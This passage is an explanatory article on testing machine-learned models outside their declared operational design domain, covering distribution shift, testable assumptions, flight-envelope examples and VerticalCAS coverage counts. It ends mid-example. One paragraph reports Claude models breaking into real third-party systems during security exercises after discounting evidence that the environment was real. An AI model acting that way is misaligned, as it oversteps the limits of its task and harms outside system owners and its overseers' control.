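# Testing a learned model outside its declared operating assumptions

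## What operating assumptions are and why a model is tested outside them

Engineers build a learned model, and regulators approve it, based on assumptions about its inputs, such as daylight only, dry roads, or patients like those in the training data. Testing outside those assumptions means deliberately breaking them, for example by dimming the light or adding rain, and recording what the model does.

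A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. To make one that finds people in photographs, developers collect photographs, mark the people in each, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the marks. The *training distribution* is the kinds of input in those examples and how often each kind occurs. If nine in ten of the photographs show people standing up and none show snow, both facts are part of the training distribution.

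Developers then check the model on held-out data, examples that they set aside before training. Suppose it gets 30 of 1,000 held-out daytime photographs wrong. Its error rate on photographs of that kind is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. Another 10,000 photographs from the same source would narrow that interval but would not measure the error rate on photographs taken at night. A held-out score estimates the average error over inputs from one distribution, P. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, Q, the error can be almost anything. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the belief that P and Q are the same the "closed-world assumption". P is itself only an approximation of the world. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns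 in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that developers only ever hold a sample of the world, and that the sample can differ from it systematically.

### The declared domain

An *operating assumption* is a stated condition on the inputs or surroundings under which a model should work. The *declared domain* is the set of inputs and conditions that satisfy every stated assumption. Engineers call it the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from driving automation, where the standard reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. An ISO vocabulary for transport systems gives the example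 of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no road construction.

Other industries have since adopted the idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extended it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). The conditions can be very simple. For an image-based railway application, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists brightness, image rotation between −30° and +30°, and displacement of the part in view by up to 5 millimetres.

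*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete declaration for a camera system from the German Aerospace Center. The system detects people on a landing pad so that an air taxi does not land on them. The declaration covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of 0 to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10° of straight down, and daylight in good weather over one airfield. The team set these limits using the available training data and engineering judgment. The aircraft itself had wider limits of up to 100 metres, 15 metres per second and 45°.

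### Two boundaries that people confuse

The declared domain is defined in a document, so its boundary differs from that of the training data, which depends on which pictures were collected. People often conflate the two. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the training distribution, and such an input can still satisfy every declared condition. Hodge and colleagues blur this distinction by also applying "OOD" to inputs outside the declared domain.

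The person detector gives four combinations. The particular poses and heights below are illustrations.

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the declared domain** | A person standing on the airfield, seen from 30 m in daylight | A person curled up on the ground, seen from 30 m in daylight |
| **Outside the declared domain** | A person standing, seen from 60 m, when the training set happens to hold many pictures from 60 m | A person standing, seen from 60 m at night |

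The curled-up person is the worrying case. The declaration covers daylight at 30 metres and doesn't mention posture, so the operator is entitled to rely on the detector, which may never have been trained on anything like it. *Person and Object Detection*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS about its own competing product, lists unusual poses and partly hidden bodies among the situations in which conventional person detectors often fail.

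The combination in the lower left, where inputs are familiar to the model but outside its declared conditions, can arise with real data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set, about 64%, fell within the landing conditions they had declared. They removed the other 4,344 before training. Otherwise, the model would have become familiar with images that the declaration excluded. They also observe that the declared conditions and the conditions covered by the training data could in theory be unrelated, and that the two overlap only because people usually collect training data to match a declaration.

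The boundaries of the declared domain and the training data don't mark where the model actually gets the answer right. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its declared domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model has not learned it properly. The model can also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, even though those settings left that sign unlearned, and you couldn't detect this failure from either boundary.

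### How the data can move

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. For an input *x* and its correct answer *y*, the joint distribution factors in two ways, *p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)*. Each standard name for a shift refers to a change in one of these factors.

- **Covariate shift**: *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* stays the same. Developers train the person detector on daytime pictures and the operator flies it at night, when a person is still a person but looks different.
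- **Label shift**: *p(y)* changes and *p(x|y)* stays the same. On an open day there are people on the landing pad in half the pictures instead of one in fifty, though each of them looks as people always did.
- **Concept shift**: *p(x)* stays the same and *p(y|x)* changes. The operator decides that someone sitting in a parked buggy now counts as a person on the pad, so an identical picture needs a different answer.

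Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as a label shift. Abrecht and colleagues describe a real case in which electric scooters appeared on roads after many detection datasets already existed. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Covariate shift can have mundane causes. Hodge and colleagues mention a camera mounting that comes loose and a software module that uses Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit.

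None of these shifts corresponds exactly to the boundary of the declared domain. Flying at night violates a declared condition, but the open day doesn't violate any.

### Why test outside

Testers run a model outside its operating assumptions to find out how much margin it has before it fails, how it fails, and whether the assumptions are true and complete.

A model can tolerate some changes in conditions much better than others. Dario and colleagues declared their runway detector for clear daylight without fog or rain, then added artificial fog to 2,212 test images. Under a strict rule for how closely the model's box must fit the runway, it made an error in 20% of the untouched images. That rose to 24%, 26% and 29% with light, medium and heavy fog. Random speckle, like that from a faulty camera sensor, raised it to 32%, 60% and 82% at three increasing levels. The comparison is rough because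 the severity steps for fog and speckle are not on a common scale. Still, someone who had read only the declaration would have expected fog to do more harm, because the declaration excluded fog and did not mention speckle.

How a model fails matters because some errors have worse consequences than others. Torens and colleagues made twelve flights with a small drone, all but the first over mannequins. They deliberately took several flights outside the declared limits by flying at 80 metres, at 10 metres or at 15 metres per second, or by tilting the camera 45°. They scored the detector on 587 randomly chosen images containing 684 mannequins. On images inside the declared domain, its precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.96 and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.87. Across all flights, precision was 0.74 and recall was 0.51. These overall figures include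 the images from inside the domain, so performance on the outside images alone must have been worse.

Those scores imply roughly 335 missed mannequins and 120 false detections over all flights, counting a badly placed box as one of each. By the team's hazard analysis, a false detection stops the aircraft from landing automatically, which is tolerable as long as it can hover, go elsewhere or call a pilot. Missing a person is worse, because the aircraft then lands with somebody underneath.

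The declaration itself may also be wrong. Christensen and colleagues call declared domains approximations of real conditions, and find that they are often incomplete because experts write them early and the links between parameters are hard to foresee. Abrecht and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can list every property of an open road that matters. The drone's twelfth flight shows what an incomplete declaration can miss. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur, then flew at a height of 40 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, all within limits. Anyone checking only height, speed and angle would have recorded a normal flight, but the measured amount of edges in the pictures fell to a tenth of its usual minimum or less. The team did check image quality separately. An aviation paper, *Data-centric Operational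 Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), reserves the word "novelty" for data that satisfy a declaration only because the declaration lacks a parameter.

So a test can fail because the system has left its operating envelope or because someone described the envelope badly. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call for methods that can tell these apart. The operator turns back in the first case, and the engineer rewrites the declaration in the second.

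### What an average hides

The best-known argument for this kind of testing is a criticism of how machine-learning researchers score models. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object that a held-out average gives every example the same weight and treats every error as equally serious. A model with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%. For example, if ten of 1,000 test images show a person crouching, a detector that misses only those ten scores 99%, the same as a detector that makes ten harmless mistakes scattered at random.

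Collecting a second test set from a new city or hospital does not solve the problem, in their view, because the tester is still averaging over a reference distribution. Software engineers instead write individual tests for corner cases and stress conditions, state in advance what the program should do, and rank the failures by severity. If a self-driving car misclassifies a can in the street and a pedestrian in the same scene, an accuracy figure counts the two errors equally.

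The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its central point is arithmetic and hardly needs one. The argument is also stronger outside the declared domain than the paper suggests. Rare cases inside the domain get a small weight in the held-out average, but cases outside it get zero weight if developers collected their data to match the declaration. Stress tests still have to be used alongside averages, because they don't measure how often the tested conditions occur. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk in the usual way, as exposure multiplied by severity, and seeing a model fail on a constructed runway that is foggy, speckled and upside down tells a tester nothing about how often such a runway turns up.

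### The objection from contracts

Many engineers would say there is no reason to test a system outside its declared domain. This view has a precedent in "design by contract", an approach to software that treats each routine as party to an agreement. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's explained it with a publisher who promises to bring out a book by 1 May if the author delivers the manuscript before 1 March. If the author is late, the publisher owes nothing. Likewise, a routine may return any result if its stated input condition does not hold. The chapter *Dependable Software* makes the same point with a compiler that receives payroll data and with access-control software for a building that has burned down. No specification could define the right behaviour in either case. For learned models, Dario and colleagues hold that images outside the declared domain should not reach the model, and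 *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding system responsible for keeping them out.

Without a boundary on the operating conditions, nobody could finish a test programme or check a supplier's promise that the model would behave well everywhere.

But a deployed model can still meet inputs outside its declared domain. The air taxi descends below 20 metres on every landing, and its person detector's declared domain does not cover those heights. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. Leahy and colleagues say that something will "inevitably" diverge from what the designers expected. Keeping outside inputs away from the model also requires a way to recognise them. In the runway study, the dataset recorded the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so the component that enforced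 the declared domain could not have stopped any foggy images. Even the driving standard that defines the ODD includes a sequence in which a car meets a condition outside its domain, the human user fails to take over, and the car stops in its lane.

The contract settles who is to blame after an accident but does nothing to prevent one. *Dependable Software* acknowledges this, allowing that outside the specification one can still pursue "the more modest goal" of preventing damage. A model therefore needs a separate, weaker pass criterion outside its declared domain, and stopping in the lane would be a reasonable way to meet it.

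## Writing assumptions that a test can check

To break an operating assumption on purpose, a tester has to know its exact limits. "Daylight in good weather", one of the conditions for the landing-pad camera, doesn't specify them. Two engineers could see the same picture of a pad at dusk under thin cloud and disagree about whether the person detector was supposed to work there. If the detector missed someone, neither could show whether the operator had left the declared domain or the model had failed inside it.

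In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe how to turn a vague concern into checkable statements. They split a general concern, such as "lack of robustness", into narrower goals until each can be assessed by measurement. For each goal, they then write a "verifiable requirement", a statement that the evidence makes either true or false. Their example is a driverless regional train. Fog and heavy rain matter a great deal for the train but hardly at all for a vehicle used only inside a factory, so the same concern leads to different requirements. They think it is generally impractical to measure robustness as a whole, but feasible to measure resistance to one well-defined condition.

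Some requirements have no natural numerical measure. For the choice of model design, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring that at least *n* independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for it. Whether they have is still a yes-or-no question. Conditions on inputs are usually easier to check because they are measurable.

### The parts of a testable assumption

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai et al.) describes a declared domain by its parameters, the values each may take and, where it matters, how often those values occur over a given period. The ranges together form a box, but the real domain is often smaller because it excludes some combinations of values. A tester also needs a way to measure each parameter while the system is in use.

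Here is "daylight" for the landing-pad camera, rewritten in that form. The values are only illustrations.

| Part | "Daylight" in a form that a test can check |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Light falling on the pad, in lux |
| Permitted range | 1,000 to 100,000 lux |
| Relation to another parameter | Below 5,000 lux the aircraft flies at 5 m/s or slower, because the camera needs a longer exposure |
| Expected frequency | Below 5,000 lux in about one landing in ten |
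| Measurement in use | A light meter beside the pad, read every second, accurate to within 10% |

The two engineers can now settle their argument. At 800 lux the operator was outside the domain, while at 1,500 lux and low speed, missing a person counts as a model failure. Because the meter is not exact, a reading of 1,000 lux could mean a true value of only about 910, so an operator who wants to be sure of staying inside the domain has to stop relying on the detector when the reading falls below 1,100.

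Relations between parameters are easy to leave out because each range looks reasonable on its own. The camera's declaration allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds of up to 10 metres per second. For a camera that points straight down, the ground moves past at an angular rate of speed divided by height, *v/h*. At 10 metres per second, that is 0.2 radians per second at a height of 50 metres and 0.5 at 20 metres. Suppose the pictures blur too much above 0.3 radians per second. The condition *v* ≤ 0.3*h* then limits the aircraft to 6 metres per second at 20 metres and allows the full 10 only from about 33 metres upwards. This condition excludes about 9% of the rectangle formed by the two ranges. A tester given only the ranges would treat a fast pass at 20 metres as an ordinary case.

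Adding an expected frequency to a statement about the surroundings makes it testable. For example, the open day at the landing pad would have violated a declaration that people appear in about 2% of landings. Under that declaration, people should be in view in about 20 of 1,000 landings, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the landings are independent, so a log showing people in 60 landings would refute it.

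A declaration can fail unnoticed in the last row of the table, as the condition excluding fog did in the runway study. An engineer who can't name the instrument for a condition should find one or write the condition in terms of something the system does measure, such as image contrast.

Writing testable assumptions is not yet routine. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA asks developers to define the domain of an AI component but doesn't tell them how, and it proposes a tabular language for doing so. When tried on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, the language produced a more detailed domain than other declarations for the same use. The added detail gives a tester more boundaries to try, but it doesn't make the declaration more accurate. Schnitzer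 and colleagues warn that a component can meet every threshold while its effect on the safety of the whole system remains unclear, so they want safety engineers, AI specialists and people who know the application to judge the evidence together.

### Three places to look for parameters

Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into three groups, which also work as a checklist.

Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the product: air temperature and pressure, wind, humidity, rain, snow, ice and dust. For optical sensors, they also include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe what the product is doing. For an aircraft, these include altitude, Mach number (its speed divided by the local speed of sound), the angles of pitch, roll and yaw, and how fast those angles change. System-health parameters describe how much of the equipment has to be working. A declaration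 may cover only a system with no faults, or it may also cover gradual wear, a failed sensor, a failed actuator or a damaged control surface.

Assumptions about the system's health are the easiest to forget because engineers tend to picture it in working order. The landing-pad camera's declaration had no entry for the lens, so the flight with tape over the lens violated none of the declared limits.

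### Seven kinds of data point

Once the boundaries are explicit, a tester can say where any data point lies relative to them. Kaakai and colleagues define these categories:

- **Nominal**: inside the domain, away from its boundary, and correct.
- **Edge case**: on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its highest or lowest permitted value.
- **Feasible corner case**: at a corner of the domain where several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that the system should handle.
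- **Infeasible corner case**: a similar combination of extremes that the system has no reason to handle, and which therefore lies outside the domain.
- **Outlier**: outside the domain. Infeasible corner cases are a special case of outliers.
- **Inlier**: apparently inside the domain, but only because of an error in processing the data, such as a wrong unit.
- **Novelty**: inside the domain only because the declaration lacks a parameter.

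The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at its limit, so every edge case would also be a corner case. The list above instead follows the worked examples, which all have two parameters at their limits.

Here, "edge case" and "corner case" describe only a position in the domain, although engineers often use them to mean "rare case". An aircraft standing on a runway at sea level is common, but its Mach number of 0 and altitude of 0 feet put it at a corner of the domain in the example below.

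### The flight envelope, worked through

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an aircraft may fly. Kaakai and colleagues assign the take-off part of an imaginary envelope to a component that contains a learned model and ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The component's specification covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The lower altitude limit is negative because some airfields lie below sea level.

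There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train a model on them, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. They leave the component's specification unchanged, so the component must still accept inputs from −1,300 to 0 feet. Its ordinary software must keep those inputs from reaching the model, either by filtering them out or by passing them to an alternative function.

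Once the aircraft is in service, heavy cargo aircraft are found to exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and the component is exposed to speeds of up to Mach 0.5. There are now three domains: the model's, the component's as specified, and the component's as operated. The category of a data point depends on which of the three it is compared with. Some entries in this table come from the paper, and the rest follow from its definitions.

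| Data point | Model (Mach 0 to 0.4, 0 to 15,000 ft) | Component as specified (Mach 0 to 0.4, −1,300 to 15,000 ft) | Component as operated (Mach 0 to 0.5, −1,300 to 15,000 ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Feasible corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.45, 5,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Nominal |
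| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

For the third row, a tester of the component has to include a take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet and require a correct response. A tester of the model alone should not expect a sensible output for that input, and should check instead that it never reaches the model. If a test report describes an input as "out of domain" without naming the layer, the reader has to guess whether that means the component's domain or the model's.

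In the last row, both parameters are at permitted extremes, but no aircraft stands still at 15,000 feet because no runway exists at that height. This relation between the parameters cuts a corner off the rectangle and leaves the irregular pentagon that Kaakai and colleagues draw.

The cargo aircraft reveal an error in the declaration, which the designers can correct in one of two ways. If they never meant the component for cargo aircraft, they should add a condition on the aircraft's type or weight. If they did, the declaration was missing a requirement, and they must raise the speed limit to Mach 0.5. They must also train the model on new data, because it was not trained on take-offs above Mach 0.4.

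Inliers are harder to detect. Suppose an aircraft is at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet, well above the take-off domain, and a scaling error divides the altitude by ten. The model receives Mach 0.35 and 2,000 feet, an ordinary input that passes a range check, and computes its answer for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues recommend comparing the value with one from a different, independent source.

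### Why novelty points to a missing parameter

In the example of novelty at 14,000 feet, a data point that belongs at Mach 0.3 gets the response for Mach 0.225. Both values are well inside the declared range, but the declaration doesn't mention air temperature, which causes the mismatch. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day than on a cold one. If all the training flights took place in cool air, the model has learned the relation between Mach number and speed only for cool air.

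The effect in the example is unrealistically large. The standard temperature at 14,000 feet is about −13°C, and air 30°C warmer would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28. Temperature alone would lower it to 0.225 only if the air were at roughly 190°C. The mechanism is the same for smaller differences.

A model that receives only Mach number and altitude returns the same answer whenever those two inputs are the same. If the correct answer at a given Mach number and altitude differs between a cold day and a hot day, the model must be wrong on at least one of those days, however much data the developers collect. The failure therefore shows that something outside the declaration affects the correct answer. In the earlier notation, *p(y|x)* has changed, as in a concept shift. If the developers add temperature to *x*, *p(y|x)* is stable again, and the hot day becomes a covariate shift that a tester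 can reproduce by choosing a temperature.

A tester who sees an unexplained failure inside the declared domain first rules out a processing error, which would make the point an inlier. The tester then looks for passing cases with nearly the same declared values and checks what else differed between them and the failure. A lasting difference is a candidate for a new declared parameter. If nothing else differs, the model may have learned that region badly, in which case the declaration needs no change.

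Engineers can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting data as outliers when an extra parameter would have shown the data to be acceptable. Kaakai and colleagues expect such errors to be found during testing, in a review of the declaration, or from records of flights in service.

### Assumptions that usually go unstated

Some assumptions are rarely declared because they held in every test the developers ran. These include assumptions about the condition of the sensor, as the taped lens showed, and about the data, the users and the test itself.

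Some assumptions concern how people made the labels, which matters because a test score compares the model's answers with those labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score higher. Schnitzer and colleagues list inaccurate labels as a separate safety concern and suggest requirements on quality control in labelling. A requirement that a test can check might be that two annotators independently mark the people in each picture and agree on at least 98% of them. Benchmarks for language models have the same problem. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it excluded 16 of the 1,251 tasks in a legal benchmark before testing because their data were defective.

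*Independence of cases.* The earlier 3% error rate, with an interval of 2% to 4%, assumed that the 1,000 held-out photographs were independent of each other. Suppose they were instead frames from 50 video clips, 20 per clip, and errors within a clip had a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 frames carry about as much information as 95 independent photographs, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 9%. The sample size is similarly overstated when a hospital counts several scans of one patient as separate cases. The declaration should therefore give the number of clips or patients as well as the number of images.

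*Who uses the system.* A declaration may describe the inputs carefully but leave unstated an assumption that the user is an adult or a trained operator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the assumption about age explicit. OpenAI trains the model to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and tests those limits in six categories of content with the protections for minors switched on. The assumption therefore has a parameter (age), a boundary (18) and a measurement made during use (the prediction). The prediction's error rate is also part of the assumption, because a 15-year-old predicted to be an adult gets the adult limits.

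Testers can check whether the test set-up is what they think it is, since small faults in it change scores. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them, because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 5 at 74.7% on a test of tool use, while the public leaderboard gave 71.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to runs in which the leaderboard's software produced no record, which the leaderboard counts as model failures.

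A false assumption about the set-up can also do damage outside the test. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the models, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly.

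"No internet access" is an easy assumption to test because any outside connection violates it. Attempting one connection before each run would have exposed the fault. Anthropic found the four incidents afterwards by searching its records, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them.

### What developers of language models declare

Physical conditions such as altitude and light level don't apply to a language model, and its users can type anything. The closest it has to a declared domain is its product pages and its *system card* or *model card*, a document in which the developer describes the model, its tests and its limits. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish some of this information: the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions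 on use.

Developers state input length more precisely than any other operating condition. They give it in tokens, the word fragments that a model's software splits text into. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists limits of 1 million tokens for the context window (the text that the model can take into account at once) and 128,000 for the output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card lists limits of up to 1 million for the context window and 64,000 for the output, and the company's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model that anyone can download, has a window of up to 256,000. A tester can check these limits almost as written, by sending one input just under the limit and another just over it. The main ambiguity is whether "1M" means 1,000,000 or the programmer's 1,048,576, a difference of nearly 5%.

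But such a test shows only that the software accepts the input. The stated window size doesn't indicate how well the model uses a fact from the middle of a million tokens. The length of document that fits also depends on the language. Tokenisers usually cut less common languages into more pieces, so the same window holds a shorter document in Yoruba than in English.

The statements on language are much looser. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 states that Claude is multilingual and typically answers in the user's language, that its output quality varies by language, and that it produces only text. A single counterexample could refute the claim that it produces only text. "Typically" needs a percentage before a test can refute it. "Output quality varies by language" is true of any model that isn't equally good in every language, so a Yoruba speaker can learn from it that quality may differ, but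 not how good the output in Yoruba will be.

The card reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on another in 11 languages, ten of them Indian. These averages could hide a much lower score in one language. For example, if 41 of the 42 languages were at 95%, the remaining one could be at 53% and the average would still be 94.0%. Nothing suggests that this is the case, but the published average can't rule it out. A testable declaration would list the languages and give a minimum score for each, and any language not on the list would count as outside the domain.

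Dates are another condition on inputs, since a model's training data don't cover events after a cutoff date. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 for "some domains" and a possible cutoff of January 2025 for others. No test could refute this statement as written, because if the model can't answer a question about an event in June 2025, the event may belong to one of the other domains. Listing the domains would make the statement testable.

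Intended use is the vaguest kind of assumption. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) card calls the system "our workhorse model" and mentions coding, knowledge work and tasks that combine text with other media. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the model as suited to the hardest technical work and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks. These are recommendations to buyers, and an easy question doesn't violate them, so they set no boundary that a tester could cross. Lists of prohibited uses, like the one in Anthropic's usage policy, come closer to setting a boundary because people can sort requests into permitted and prohibited ones and measure how often they agree.

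The cards also contain little information about expected frequencies, and a reader can mistake the figures in them for frequencies. For example, OpenAI built one set of safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

The Fable 5.2 page states one condition that directly affects testers. When safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, an older or less capable Claude model often answers it instead. Somebody who tests Fable 5.2 on biology may therefore be measuring another model for part of the test. Substitution also occurred in Anthropic's own tool-use test of Fable 5.1, where 11 of 324 trials triggered a refusal and the substitute model completed them partly or entirely. A tester can record which model produced each answer and report the two groups separately.

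## Choosing tests inside the declared domain

Even when the declared domain has exact limits, it is too large to test point by point. Testers usually divide the range of each variable into intervals, called bins. A *cell* is one combination of bins, and *coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one test. Operating assumptions reduce the number of cells. Holding a variable constant removes a dimension from the grid of cells, and relating two variables rules out some of their combinations.

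### Counting the cells of a collision-avoidance system

VerticalCAS is a research system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) published it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* as a simplified relative of ACAS X, a family of systems for real aircraft. VerticalCAS uses neural networks to prevent near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

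Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked out how many cells a complete test of VerticalCAS would need. They divided its five variables like this:

| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to one's own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
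| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible advisories | 9 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues cut it to 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 by giving two of the variables one bin each. The intruder's vertical rate needs only one bin because the intruder flew level in all the simulated encounters. They put all nine previous advisories into one bin because the system uses the previous advisory to keep its advice consistent from second to second, and they wanted to test its response to the geometry of the encounter.

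The second of these cuts is riskier than it looks. Julian and Kochenderfer's design uses nine separate networks, one for each previous advisory. If the tested version keeps that design, a cell can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has received an input from that cell.

The next reduction comes from physics. With a level intruder, only one's own aircraft can close the vertical gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. In *t* seconds the gap can shrink by at most 53.3*t* feet. For the aircraft to end up within 100 feet of each other, the gap now can be no larger than

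*h*<sub>max</sub>(*t*) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3*t*).

Ten seconds before closest approach, the bound is 633 feet, so an intruder 900 feet above is out of reach and the tester can leave out that cell. The bound reaches the full 1,500 feet at 1,400 / 53.3 ≈ 26 seconds before closest approach, and the tester can't safely leave out any altitude in the range earlier than that. If the tester judges each cell by its midpoint, the bound keeps 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time. With 32 vertical rates for each combination, that makes 152,832 cells.

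Stefani and colleagues then removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as those where one's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. That halved the number of vertical rates to test at each altitude and left 76,416 cells.

They compared both grids with 1.97 million rows of data logged in earlier simulations. The rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells in the full grid (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells that met the physical constraints (2.62%). So the constraints discarded more than two thirds of the cells that the simulations had visited. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and consecutive rows from one encounter are nearly identical, so a large log can still cover few cells.

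The percentage fell, but the number of missing cells also fell, from 185,545 to 74,415. The script lists them, and the tester can convert each one back into an altitude, a rate and a time, then simulate an encounter that passes through it.

A coverage figure also depends on the width of the bins, so it means little unless the widths are reported with it. Halving the width in all three remaining variables would multiply the number of cells by eight and sharply lower the percentage on the same data. Stefani and colleagues chose altitude bins of 30 feet, a little less than the height of an Airbus A320. They would like finer bins where a small difference matters more to safety, but used equal widths in this demonstration.

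### Letting the intruder climb

Intruders flew level in the simulated encounters, but real intruders climb and descend. If the tester drops the level-flight assumption and lets the intruder change altitude as fast as one's own aircraft, the maximum closing rate doubles to 106.7 feet per second. The bound at ten seconds before closest approach rises from 633 to 1,167 feet, so the intruder 900 feet above is back in the test set. The bound reaches the full range at about 13 seconds instead of 26.

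By the same midpoint count, 5,388 combinations of altitude and time remain, including 612 that were previously excluded. The number of cells grows mainly because the intruder's vertical rate needs its 32 bins again, which gives 1,024 pairs of rates. At any given altitude difference, 496 of the pairs bring the aircraft closer and 496 move them apart. In the other 32, both rates fall in the same bin, and a cautious tester keeps those along with the 496 closing pairs, for a total of 528. Dropping the one assumption therefore leaves 5,388 × 528 = 2,844,864 cells, about 37 times as many as before, and few teams would try to test that many one by one.

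Before adding those cells, the tester should check whether the model receives the intruder's vertical rate. Julian and Kochenderfer removed that input from their networks because they were studying level intruders. Such a network can react to an intruder's climb only as the relative altitude changes. Failures in the new cells would therefore point to a missing input, like the air temperature in the take-off example.

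The limit of 3,200 feet per minute is also an assumption. VerticalCAS as first published covers vertical rates of up to 6,000 feet per minute. At that rate, the bound would reach 1,500 feet at 14 seconds even if the intruder were flying level.

### Encounters in which the aircraft move apart

Removing the diverging encounters halved the test set. The removal is harmless only if an aircraft that is moving away keeps moving away until the closest approach.

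Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below a level intruder and is descending at 500 feet per minute, with 40 seconds until the two pass. If it keeps descending at that rate, they will pass 533 feet apart vertically. Suppose instead that after ten seconds the pilot starts to climb at 600 feet per minute, which is not an extreme manoeuvre. The gap grows to 283 feet before the climb begins, then closes, and the aircraft passes 17 feet above the intruder, well inside the 100-foot limit.

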